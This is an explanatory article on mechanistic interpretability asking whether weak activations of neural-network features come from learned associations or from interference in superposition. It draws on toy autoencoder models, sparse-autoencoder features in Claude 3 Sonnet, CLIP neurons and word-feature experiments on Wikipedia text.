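# Weak feature activations: learned association or interference from superposition?

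## What a weak activation is and what can cause it

A weak activation is a response from a unit in an artificial neural network that is above zero but far below the unit's strongest responses. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of its neurons fires strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for Mike Pence. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, has a feature that responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's own graph shows that the feature is also slightly active on a great deal of text unrelated to the bridge, as the forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* pointed out.

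The obvious explanation for the Pence response is a learned association. Trump and Pence held office together and appear in the same photographs and captions, so a network trained on captions could easily learn to link them. The stray responses of the bridge feature look more like noise. In theory, such noise arises because networks pack many features into a small space, so their directions overlap and activity in one leaks into the readings of others. But both explanations rest on how plausible the pairing looks to a person, because the source of a small positive response can't be determined from its value alone.

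### Features as directions

A network processes an image or a passage of text in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

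A list of a thousand activations is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and much of the research on what networks represent relies on this geometric view. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) do not call this assumption trivial, but they think both experiment and theory support it. They also admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily.

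When a feature's direction lies along one axis of the activation space, a single neuron tracks the feature. Often the direction isn't aligned with an axis, and this alone can produce weak responses. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each aligned with a different neuron. If both directions are rotated together by 20 degrees, one neuron responds to its own feature at 94% strength and to the other at 34%. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back would restore the original arrangement. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45-degree version of this example to show that a neuron can look polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated concepts) even when no features overlap. A weak response in a neuron is therefore poorer evidence of superposition than a weak response measured along a feature's own direction.

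### Superposition, interference and the readout equation

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions can have at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features have to overlap with others.

Training can favour this arrangement because most features are sparse, or absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent features, each present with probability *p*, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A readout with a ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it appears alone and fails only when both appear, because they cancel out. The expected squared error, added over the two features, is 2*p*². A network that stored one feature and ignored the other would have an error of *p*. For features present 5% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces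 the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The calculation assumes that the features occur independently, which is not true of many real concepts.

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small model that compresses a list of feature values *x* into a shorter list and then tries to recover the original. A matrix *W* does the compressing, and its column $W_i$ is the direction of feature *i*. Written out for one feature, the readout is:

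$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2\, x_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j \;+\; b_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the observed activation. The term $\|W_i\|^2 x_i$ is the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. For a feature that the model represents fully, that squared length is close to 1, so the term is close to the feature's true value. The sum is the interference. Each other feature *j* contributes its value times the dot product of the two directions, which is zero if they are perpendicular, positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is greater. The bias $b_i$ shifts the total, and a negative bias acts as a threshold that small positive interference does not reach. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the matrix of these dot products as a measure of the distortion that comes with extra capacity. The off-diagonal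 entries are minimal when compression is low and substantial when it is high.

In the model of Elhage and colleagues, with five features, two dimensions and features absent 90% of the time, the five feature directions formed a pentagon. If each direction has length 1, neighbours have a dot product of about 0.31 and non-neighbours about −0.81. If there is no bias and only one feature is active, at a value of 1, that feature reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the ReLU sets the other two to zero. The two readings of 0.31 are entirely interference, since neither of those features is in the input. A bias of −0.31 would remove them but would also lower the correct reading to 0.69.

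When two features that are not neighbours are active, the absent feature between them receives 0.31 from each and reads 0.62, while the two active features reduce each other's readings to 0.19. The absent feature therefore has a stronger reading than either feature that is present. Two dimensions leave very little room for features, so large language models should not be expected to look like this in general. But the example shows that an activation's size alone does not reliably reveal its origin.

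A learned association appears in the same equation as part of $x_i$. If a network's earlier layers compute a value of 0.2 for "Trump" when the input is Pence's face, then $x_i$ is 0.2 and the weak activation accurately reflects it. Interference comes from the sum instead. The two causes are less distinct when two concepts often occur together, because training can then shape the overlap between their directions to match, so that the interference itself reflects an association.

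### Reading features out of a real model

Researchers can look up *W* in a toy model, but in a trained language model they have to estimate the feature directions, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite the large model's activations as a sum of a few features from a big dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary (again a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU), and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that activation and adds up the results. Training penalises both the gap between the rebuilt activations and the originals and the total feature activation. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input.

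Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). The "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is one entry in the largest dictionary.

A feature activation in a sparse autoencoder differs from the toy equation in two ways that matter for weak activations. First, the autoencoder's encoder weights are not the same as its feature directions, so interference depends on the overlap between one feature's encoder weights and the other features' directions. Second, the list of features leaves out part of the language model's activations. Shi and colleagues give a general form with a signal term, a cross-talk term (the interference) and a residual term for what is left out. The residual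 can be large. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. A weak feature activation may therefore come from the autoencoder itself and not correspond to anything in how the language model's later layers respond to the same activations.

### The candidate explanations

Templeton and colleagues observed that strong activations of their features nearly always fit the feature's label, but that the fit gets worse as activation weakens. They offered several possible reasons and did not choose between them.

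The strength of an activation may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present. A passage that describes a foggy strait and a red suspension bridge without naming them is good but incomplete evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the bridge's feature could take a middling value as a result. On this account, the weak activation is about the labelled concept.

Alternatively, the feature may respond most to central examples and a little to related ideas. The bridge feature appears to fire weakly for other San Francisco landmarks, as with Trump and Pence. Unlike the confidence explanation, this one predicts a weak response to a clear photograph of Alcatraz. The photograph plainly does not show the bridge, so the response cannot reflect uncertainty about what is in the picture.

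Dictionary learning may cause weak activations. The autoencoder's architecture may be unable to separate features cleanly, so that a single dictionary entry picks up parts of several. A better dictionary for the same model might then make the weak activations disappear.

Templeton and colleagues also suggest interference inside the language model as a possible cause. If features are not exactly perpendicular, it could be harder for Sonnet itself to activate them on precisely the right examples. Even a perfect dictionary would then show the weak activations, because they would be present in the model.

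Finally, the label may be slightly wrong, most simply by being too narrow. Researchers name a feature after the examples that activate it most, so errors in the name show up mainly in weaker activations. One feature in the smallest dictionary, labelled "transit infrastructure", responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. That response seems stray under the given label but reasonable under a broader one, such as "ways of getting through something". Templeton and colleagues read it as a generalisation of the core concept, and they report that weaker activations often keep some connection to the core concept.

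Weak activations can therefore have causes other than association and interference. Activation by related ideas counts as association, and graded confidence usually does too, because it depends on the network having learned which clues go with which concept. A flawed dictionary or a badly chosen label is neither, and an investigator has to deal with both problems before the question of association or interference is well posed.

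### Where it comes from and whether the model uses it

The origin of a weak activation does not determine whether the network uses it. An activation is used if something downstream would differ without it, whether the effect is helpful or harmful. The next threshold can remove a weak activation that comes from a learned association, and interference can exceed the threshold and change the output.

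| | Later computation uses it | Later computation does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Association** | The Trump neuron's faint response to Mike Pence helps CLIP to represent Pence. | A "morning" neuron fires faintly for a picture of breakfast, and the next layer's threshold removes the response. |
| **Interference** | Two pentagon features raise an absent third to 0.62, and the next layer responds as if the third were present. | One pentagon feature raises its neighbour to 0.31, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the reading. |

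Goh and colleagues observed CLIP's faint responses to Pence and to breakfast. What happens to the breakfast response afterwards is hypothetical, as is the layer that follows the pentagon. For Pence, they say that most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, so CLIP represents them with a combination of neurons, often conceptually related ones. This claim about how CLIP represents Pence doesn't show that its output would change if the Trump neuron did not activate.

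Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, the claim is only that a decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. At a much higher level, the claim is that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the proposed pathway. Evidence for the lower claim does not establish the higher one, and a feature that people can describe well in words may still play no part in what the network does.

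Templeton and colleagues expect the weakest activations to be "not especially meaningful". They had seen that rounding activations below a threshold down to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and they say the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. This is fair evidence that the weakest activations contribute little to reconstructing the model's internal state. It doesn't show where they come from, and it is only indirect evidence about whether the model uses them, since a small part of an internal state can still matter to a particular output. A commenter on the forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* says that removing small activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones.

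### What depends on the answer

Bias is the most sensitive case. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the CLIP findings, includes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. If responses like these are associations, they are evidence of prejudice absorbed from the training data. If they are interference, they are not evidence of what the network has learned about either group, although they could still do damage if later layers use them. Goh and colleagues ask separately whether such neurons reflect prejudice in the stimuli they respond to and whether the network uses them downstream to produce biased behaviour. They also warn that a neuron can fire weakly and spuriously for part of a world map. Before calling a neuron regional, they want to see it respond to the same region on several maps and to the names of countries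 or cities there.

Weak activations also pose a practical problem for monitoring. Suppose an operator wants to shut a system down whenever its "code error" feature fires too much. According to the forum post, this would produce too many false alarms, because the feature also fires on many things that are not code errors, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors. Raising the threshold discards noise if the weak activations are interference, but if they express graded confidence, it discards signs of subtle errors, which are probably the ones that most need a monitor.

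Weak activations also matter for tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes its output. The same commenter imagines a feature in a later layer that is a weighted sum of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature. A researcher who understands the bridge feature only when it is strongly active can explain the later feature when the text is plainly about the bridge, but not when both inputs are weak. Weak inputs like these are far more common than strong ones. The researcher can leave them out of the circuit diagram without losing anything if they are interference that the model filters out, but if the model computes with them, the diagram is wrong for most of the text on which the later feature is active.

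## How much weak firing crowded directions produce by chance

Before treating a weak activation as a learned association, an investigator needs to know how much weak firing would happen with no associations. The natural null hypothesis is that concepts occur independently of each other, and that feature directions overlap only because the space is too small to keep them apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that when features are sparse and only weakly correlated, interference behaves as unstructured noise, nearly uncorrelated with the true value of the feature it disturbs. Real concepts are not independent, so the null hypothesis is not exactly true, but it gives a baseline for chance firing. A weak activation below that baseline is poor evidence that the network has learned a link between two concepts.

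### Independent features in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues ran their first experiments on data of this kind. Each input is a list of *n* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, whatever the other values are. The model compresses the list to *d* numbers and rebuilds it with the ReLU readout given earlier. Training minimises

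$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $x'_i$ is the rebuilt value and $I_i$ is a weight for the importance of feature *i*. No feature carries any information about another, so if one feature in the trained model responds to another, the response is interference.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the ReLU. It learned only the *d* most important features, however sparse the data. The ReLU model did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, it fitted in extra ones by letting directions overlap, first among the less important features and eventually among the most important. In the smallest version, which had five features and two dimensions, the model represented two dense features in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair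 pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

The loss explains why opposite directions come first. With five features that are each absent 90% of the time, about 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. On those inputs, negative interference adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. Positive interference does increase the loss, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) accordingly counts positive dot products as the harmful ones. An antipodal pair has only negative interference. The pentagon makes room for a fifth feature but introduces some positive interference.

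In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features settled into small regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. The shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature could interfere only with the few others in its own shape. If large models worked like this, a feature whose concept was absent would respond weakly to a few specific other concepts and not at all to the rest. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that the geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

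Two further results show that chance interference can be uneven or large. In the pentagon, making one feature more frequent caused the others to move away from it, and making it rarer caused them to move closer. Rare concepts should therefore receive more interference than common ones. The other result, from a comment by Tom McGrath published with the paper, concerns two features in one dimension. As Shi and colleagues report it, when both features are important and not very sparse, a model without a bias can give them the same direction, with a weight of about 0.71 each, even though the features are independent. Either feature alone then produces a reading of 0.5 on both. Someone who saw only the readings could easily mistake this for a strong association.

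### The pentagon with a bias

In the earlier pentagon example, a bias of −0.31 was enough to cancel the false readings from a single active feature. With two active features it can fail. These are the outputs with that bias when all directions have length 1 and the active features have a value of 1:

| Active features | Output for each active feature | False outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.69 | None |
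| Two neighbours | 1 | None |
| Two non-neighbours | 0 | 0.31 for the feature between them |

In the last row, without the bias, the absent feature reads 0.62 and the two active features read 0.19. The bias removes only half of the absent feature's reading but takes the active features below zero, so the model's only positive output is for the absent feature.

Elhage and colleagues found that the corners of the trained pentagons lie off the unit circle, because the model uses a slight negative bias and adjusts the length of its directions to compensate. This partly offsets the shrinkage in the first row. For a single active feature to read exactly 1 and its neighbours exactly 0, the squared length has to be 1.45 and the bias −0.45. With these settings, a feature whose true value is 0.31 or less still reads zero, even when nothing else is active. The hypothetical 0.2 that Pence's face contributed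 to the Trump feature would disappear along with the noise.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between a pair of features. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the other is not, and the network has to avoid reading the absent one as present. The 0.31 on a neighbour is an example, and a threshold can remove it. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and the network has to register both at the right strength. An active feature in the table always has a true value of 1, but its output is 0.69, 1 or 0 depending on which other features are active. A threshold can't fix this, because medium and high outputs have to mean the same thing.

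When features are sparse, alternating interference is also much more common than simultaneous interference. If each feature is present with probability *p*, exactly one of a given pair is present with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and both are present with probability *p*². For *p* = 0.05 these are 9.5% and 0.25%. The false output of 0.31 in the table is alternating interference from two sources at once, so it is as rare as the simultaneous kind. The benefit of representing a feature also grows in proportion to *p*. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the harm from simultaneous interference mainly determines whether superposition is worthwhile. We can therefore expect networks with sparse features to contain a good deal of alternating interference, which is the kind that produces weak readings of absent features.

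They add that interference is worse for graded features than for features that are either on or off, because a small value of the right feature looks like a large value of an interfering one. The phrase "social security" is either present in a text or absent, but whether the text is in French may depend on many small pieces of evidence, and a network may treat the result as something like a probability. So weak activations are hardest to distinguish from interference in graded features, where they are also most likely to express real but partial evidence.

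### Many features in random directions

The simplest assumption for a space with thousands of dimensions is that each feature's direction is random. If we rotate the space so that one unit direction lies along the first axis, its dot product with another random unit direction is the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of the other direction's *d* coordinates, one per dimension, add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*. The dot product has a mean of zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*.

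If *k* features are active at a value of 1, the reading of an absent feature is the sum of *k* such dot products. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the interference is

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

For 4,096 dimensions and 64 active features, this is 0.125. The width is realistic: *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives it for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, which has to read scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items out of those 4,096 dimensions. The 64 active features are only an illustration. With 100,000 absent features and a normal distribution, the expected number of false readings is:

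| Reading above | Standard deviations | Absent features above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 15,900 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2,280 |
| 0.375 | 3 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

At a cut-off of 0.375, false detections outnumber the 64 features actually present by two to one. At 0.5, there are about three false detections, and nearly all the real features still pass the cut-off because their readings are 1 plus or minus about 0.12. False detections increase with the number of active features. With 300 active features (the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than that per token), the standard deviation in a space of this width rises to 0.27, and about eleven absent features would read above 1.

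Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that rescaling the activations doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor. Vompa uses the same assumptions to bound the largest false reading. In the example with 64 active features, the bound implies that with 99% probability all absent features read between about -0.72 and 0.72. Vompa also compared a normal approximation with simulations of up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The approximation closely matched the observed failure rates where failures were rare. This is good evidence for the arithmetic, but not for the assumption that a trained model's directions are random.

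A single unrelated feature can also produce a noticeable response. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and then nudged them apart. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other was still about 0.15, four times the typical overlap of 0.036. When such a neighbour fires at full strength, it adds up to 0.15 to the reading of an unrelated concept. Because this happens every time, a repeatable pairing is not by itself evidence of an association.

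Increasing a model's width reduces these accidental pairings much more effectively than reducing the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, would need a billion features to be equally crowded. For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical feature's largest overlap with another is only about 0.07. If only one feature is active, at a value of 1, a reading of 0.2 on another feature would be almost 13 standard deviations out, so random overlap can't plausibly explain it, but the same reading is unremarkable in an ordinary input with 64 active features.

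### How far the estimate can be trusted

A trained network might arrange its directions with less overlap than chance would, but the room for improvement is small. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on overlap. For *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs add up to at least *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d*. The pentagon meets this bound, at 7.5, where random directions would average 10. But with 100,000 features and 4,096 dimensions, the best possible total is only 4% below the random one, and the standard deviation falls from 0.125 to about 0.122. Training can still determine which features overlap, and this matters a great deal when some concepts occur together and others never do.

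The estimate is less reliable for rare features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) analyses an arrangement in which the more frequent features overlap only slightly with all others, while the rest share a narrow range of directions and can overlap heavily with one another. In such a model, the table would understate the false readings that one rare feature produces on another.

It also assumes that the active features are a random selection, so that positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. In the worst case, all the overlaps are positive. Sixty-four overlaps of 1/64 then add up to 1, and an absent feature reads as fully present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when the same ReLU readout, with on-or-off features, gives outputs above zero for exactly the features that are present. For random inputs and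 well-spread directions, it proves that this happens with high probability for up to roughly *d*/log *n* active features. If it has to happen for every possible combination of active features, the limit drops to roughly √*d*.

When all overlaps between directions have the same size, the limit on how many features can be active at once is exact. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, it would be 33, if such an arrangement exists at that size. Each overlap would be 0.0153, so 33 active features could raise the reading of an absent feature to 0.505, and 32 others could lower the reading of a present one to 0.510. A threshold between those two values would always separate present features from absent ones, but with 34 active features no threshold would.

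Other linear readouts have the same problem. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the width that any single linear readout needs to be accurate for every combination of *k* active features, and this width grows nearly as *k*². Vompa shows that a width proportional to *k* log *n* is enough for a typical input. The typical case is the right comparison for weak activations on ordinary text, while the worst case is more relevant to deliberate attacks, which can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces.

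Nonlinear methods can do better than any of these readouts, so the estimate doesn't apply to every sparse autoencoder or to everything a later layer might compute. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also assume that a feature is either 0 or 1, because no threshold could recover every present feature if some had arbitrarily small values. Their results show that a threshold can remove interference when no feature is truly weakly active, but they don't support the claim that whatever lies below the threshold is noise.

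### What chance interference should look like

Under the null hypothesis, the weak reading of an absent feature depends entirely on what else is active. If a researcher keeps a faint cue for the labelled concept and changes everything around it, a learned association should contribute about the same amount each time. The interference in the 64-feature example would vary by about 0.125 between contexts, often changing sign. Interference from a single close neighbour is an exception, because it stays the same whenever that neighbour fires at the same strength.

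Under the null hypothesis, the reading should also be predictable from the dot products between the readout's weights and the active features' directions. An investigator who knows every active feature's value and direction can add up the interference and subtract it, and nothing should remain for an absent feature. Overlaps among the feature directions alone can mislead, because a readout's weights can differ from those directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* constructs cases in which different features have highly correlated directions and a linear readout still works. The test needs a fairly complete list of features, and it is much less informative if training has aligned the directions of concepts that occur together, because the dot products then reflect that association.

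Chance readings should fall on both sides of zero before the nonlinearity. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so a researcher who looks only at activations sees the feature sometimes fire faintly but doesn't see that it is pushed down just as often. A learned association should instead raise the readings on related inputs. Small models don't show the balance between positive and negative readings well, since each direction in the pentagon has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81. For perfectly even arrangements with more than *d* + 1 features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that at most one direction can have overlaps that are mostly of one sign. Features that are active on nearly every input can still add a constant offset, so the bias in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorem for random inputs subtracts the average interference.

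Chance interference should also decline as models get wider. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions halves its standard deviation, from 0.125 to about 0.06, if the number of active features stays the same. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* derives the same square-root decline for the overlaps of well-represented features, so the resulting squared error falls in proportion to 1/*d*. Shi and colleagues say that fits to real language models support a connection between superposition and scaling, but that the mechanism has not yet been established. A learned association has no obvious reason to shrink with width. However, comparing models of different widths is complicated because a wider model may represent more features and have more of them active at once. Neurons can also respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons to represent them separately. Shi and colleagues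 describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights placed several features on one neuron, and training did not separate them.

Finally, the concepts that activate a feature by chance should have no common theme. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons like this in the early layers of Pythia, EleutherAI's family of language models. One neuron in the smallest model fires for "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. This mixture is a bigger problem for a person labeling the neuron than for the network. In a larger Pythia model, they took three neurons that respond to "social security" among other things. The sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This works because the neurons' other triggers differ, so their stray responses seldom add up.

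## Toy models in which concepts occur together

The chance baseline assumes that concepts appear independently, but real concepts don't. "December" and "Christmas" appear in the same articles, while "barometric" and "Beatles" almost never do. Training can shape the overlaps between directions to match these patterns, so a weak activation can be both interference and a learned association.

### Pairs that always appear together

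Elhage and colleagues varied which features were active together in their artificial data. In a correlated set, the features are either all zero or all active, and each active feature takes its own random value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time. They trained models with only two dimensions so they could plot every direction on a page.

With two correlated pairs, the two features in each pair ended up perpendicular. With two anticorrelated pairs, they pointed in opposite directions. Three correlated pairs were too many for the space, so the features formed a hexagon, with those in each pair side by side. When features were too dense even for that, the two in each pair merged into a single direction.

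Associated features first avoid overlapping because features that are active together can distort each other's readings, and in this data a feature's value can't be predicted from its partner's, except that it isn't zero. Features that are never active together don't have this problem, since opposite directions produce only negative interference.

The effect was strong in a larger model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. Directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and nearly all the overlap was between the sets. In a network like this, a weak response to an associated concept could hardly be interference, because associated concepts barely overlap. Interference and association would then be separate explanations, as people usually assume.

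Suppose the hexagon is regular and each direction has a squared length of 2/3. Every feature then has a dot product of 1/3 with its partner on one side and 1/3 with an unrelated feature on the other. When both partners are active at 1, each receives 2/3 from itself and 1/3 from its partner, for a total of 1. Their unrelated neighbours receive a total of zero, because one partner adds 1/3 and the other subtracts 1/3. The overlap between partners is constructive interference that supplies a third of the correct value.

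Now suppose that only one of the partners appears. Its reading is 2/3, and the readings for its absent partner and the unrelated neighbour are both 1/3. The partner's false reading exists because the two features always occurred together in training, while the neighbour's is a side effect of the crowding. Both false readings come from the same term of the readout equation, and an investigator could tell them apart only by using the training data.

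Merging removes even more information. If a model has room for only one of two correlated features *a* and *b*, it represents their principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards the difference between them. Either feature alone then reads as 0.5 on both. McGrath's example of two independent features in one dimension gave the same reading, so we can't tell from a reading of 0.5 whether the concepts were associated. Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features in the three pairs were active. The features in every pair kept separate directions when active up to about 5% of the time, and all pairs had merged by about 25%.

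### Two sets that never meet

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied exclusion on a larger scale in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They trained a similar model on two sets of 100 features. Each input has two active features, chosen at random from the same set and given random values between 0 and 1, so features from different sets never occur together.

The effective weights between features in the same set had a very different distribution from those between features in different sets. The weights between sets varied more and included very large negative values, which fits the opposite directions in the two-dimensional models. Some of the largest overlaps are therefore negative and never show up as activations, although they are some of the clearest traces of the training data.

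Olah and colleagues describe the features in each set as correlated, but the correlation between any two of them is tiny. If the sets are used equally often, each feature is active on 1% of inputs. Two features from the same set are then both active on 0.0101% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The experiment is therefore evidence about how exclusion affects overlaps, and provides little evidence about the effect of positive association. Olah and colleagues also ask readers to have low confidence in all the note's claims.

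### Interference that carries the signal

Artificial pairs and sets are much simpler than language, where a word can be linked to hundreds of others with different strengths. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues instead used words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as features. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) and marks each of the 10,000 words with a 1 if it occurs in them and a 0 if it doesn't. They used about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation.

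The model is the same ReLU autoencoder as before. Because the features are words, Prieto and colleagues know which ones are present in each sample and can calculate how much each word contributes to every other word's reading. They also trained a version without the ReLU, for which the optimal solution is known.

That linear version explains how interference can help. Write $f_i$ for the true value of feature *i*, $w_i$ for its direction, $\mathcal{I}_i$ for the interference and $\varepsilon_i$ for the error, which is the true value minus the rebuilt one. Leaving aside the bias, which only corrects for each feature's average, the readout equation without its ReLU can be rearranged as

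$$\mathcal{I}_i = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\, f_i - \varepsilon_i .$$

The best linear model with *m* dimensions keeps the *m* principal components of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. If *m* such directions describe the data completely (its rank is *m* or less), the error is zero. The interference is then $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$, which is proportional to the signal. A feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 gets 30% of its reading from itself and 70% from the features that accompany it. When the feature is absent, the contributions from the other features cancel exactly.

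Perfect constructive interference would produce no weak activations of absent features. Such activations appear when the data has more structure than the model can represent, as real text does. The reconstructed value of an absent feature is then entirely error, but the error follows a pattern because the model distributes each word's influence according to what varies together in the data.

A simple example is a linear model that represents the twelve months in two dimensions. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. The best linear model then places the months evenly around a circle, and each month's direction has a squared length of 1/6, or 0.167. If a text mentions only January, the reading for January rises by 0.167 above its base rate. The readings for December and February rise by 0.144, those for November and March rise by 0.083, and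 the reading for July falls by 0.167. The model barely distinguishes January from February, but it represents that the text is about winter.

This also partly explains the disagreement with the earlier experiments, in which associated features were perpendicular when possible. The active values in the artificial pairs were random, so giving two partners a single direction would lose the difference between their values. Prieto and colleagues note that every principal component in that data carries a significant share of the variance. In the Wikipedia samples, by contrast, words are either present or absent, and a few components can summarise much of the variation. A neighbour can help a feature more when its value better predicts the feature's own.

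### When training favours this solution

A model with a ReLU can filter interference with a negative bias, as in the pentagon, or arrange the feature directions so that much of the interference is useful. Prieto and colleagues call a feature's representation linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover the feature accurately despite the overlaps, and non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

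The first test used 12 artificial features with month-like correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circle as the linear model. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs instead, which require at least six dimensions. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the weights no longer reflected the correlations in the data.

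Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favours the linear solution. To filter interference and still read each feature at full strength, a model needs directions with a length of about 1, so their total squared length is roughly the number of features. In the linear solution, the total is *m*, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 in the linear solution. The reduction is worthwhile if the data is close enough to low rank for 1,000 components to reconstruct it well.

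The Wikipedia models followed this pattern. With 200 dimensions, a two-dimensional map of the word directions showed distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Two other mapping methods also produced the clusters. Longer samples made the representations more linear, because each sample contains more words and the shared patterns become stronger.

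Weak activations may also depend on the stage of training. Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network with correlated features first learned something close to the principal components and only later learned a better non-linear arrangement. If large networks behave similarly, features that are not yet fully separated could respond to one another because of correlations, and longer training would remove those responses.

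### Christmas, the Beatles and the months

The two mechanisms work together for the word "Christmas". When it is the only word in the input, its reading is 0.2, although the correct value is 1. In ordinary samples, "December", "day" and other related words add to the reading. Interference brings the reading closer to 1 in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas". When related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false response.

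This reverses the usual reading of weak activations, in which interference is faint noise around a clean signal. A response of 0.2 on the "Christmas" feature could come from an input that does contain the word, in a setting so unusual that nothing else in the input adds to the response. The feature's strong responses, by contrast, consist largely of interference.

The pattern is more extreme for rarer words. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members have almost no reading when they appear alone. In real samples, the model still recovers more than half of their variance, because the words raise one another's readings. The feature for "mbar", a unit of air pressure, relies on "barometric" and "inHg" (inches of mercury), and interference improves its reading in every validation sample that contains "mbar".

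The months form a circle in the compressed representation, as they do in the principal components of the data. Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, so "Christmas" is close to "December". A text that mentions all 12 months doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because contributions from opposite sides of the circle nearly cancel. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance, even though none of the months are perpendicular to one another.

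Not all words behave like the months. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5 for successful recovery and found 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent. Another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, so the model needed the ReLU to recover them. More than half the vocabulary was in neither group, presumably because the model did not recover those words well enough.

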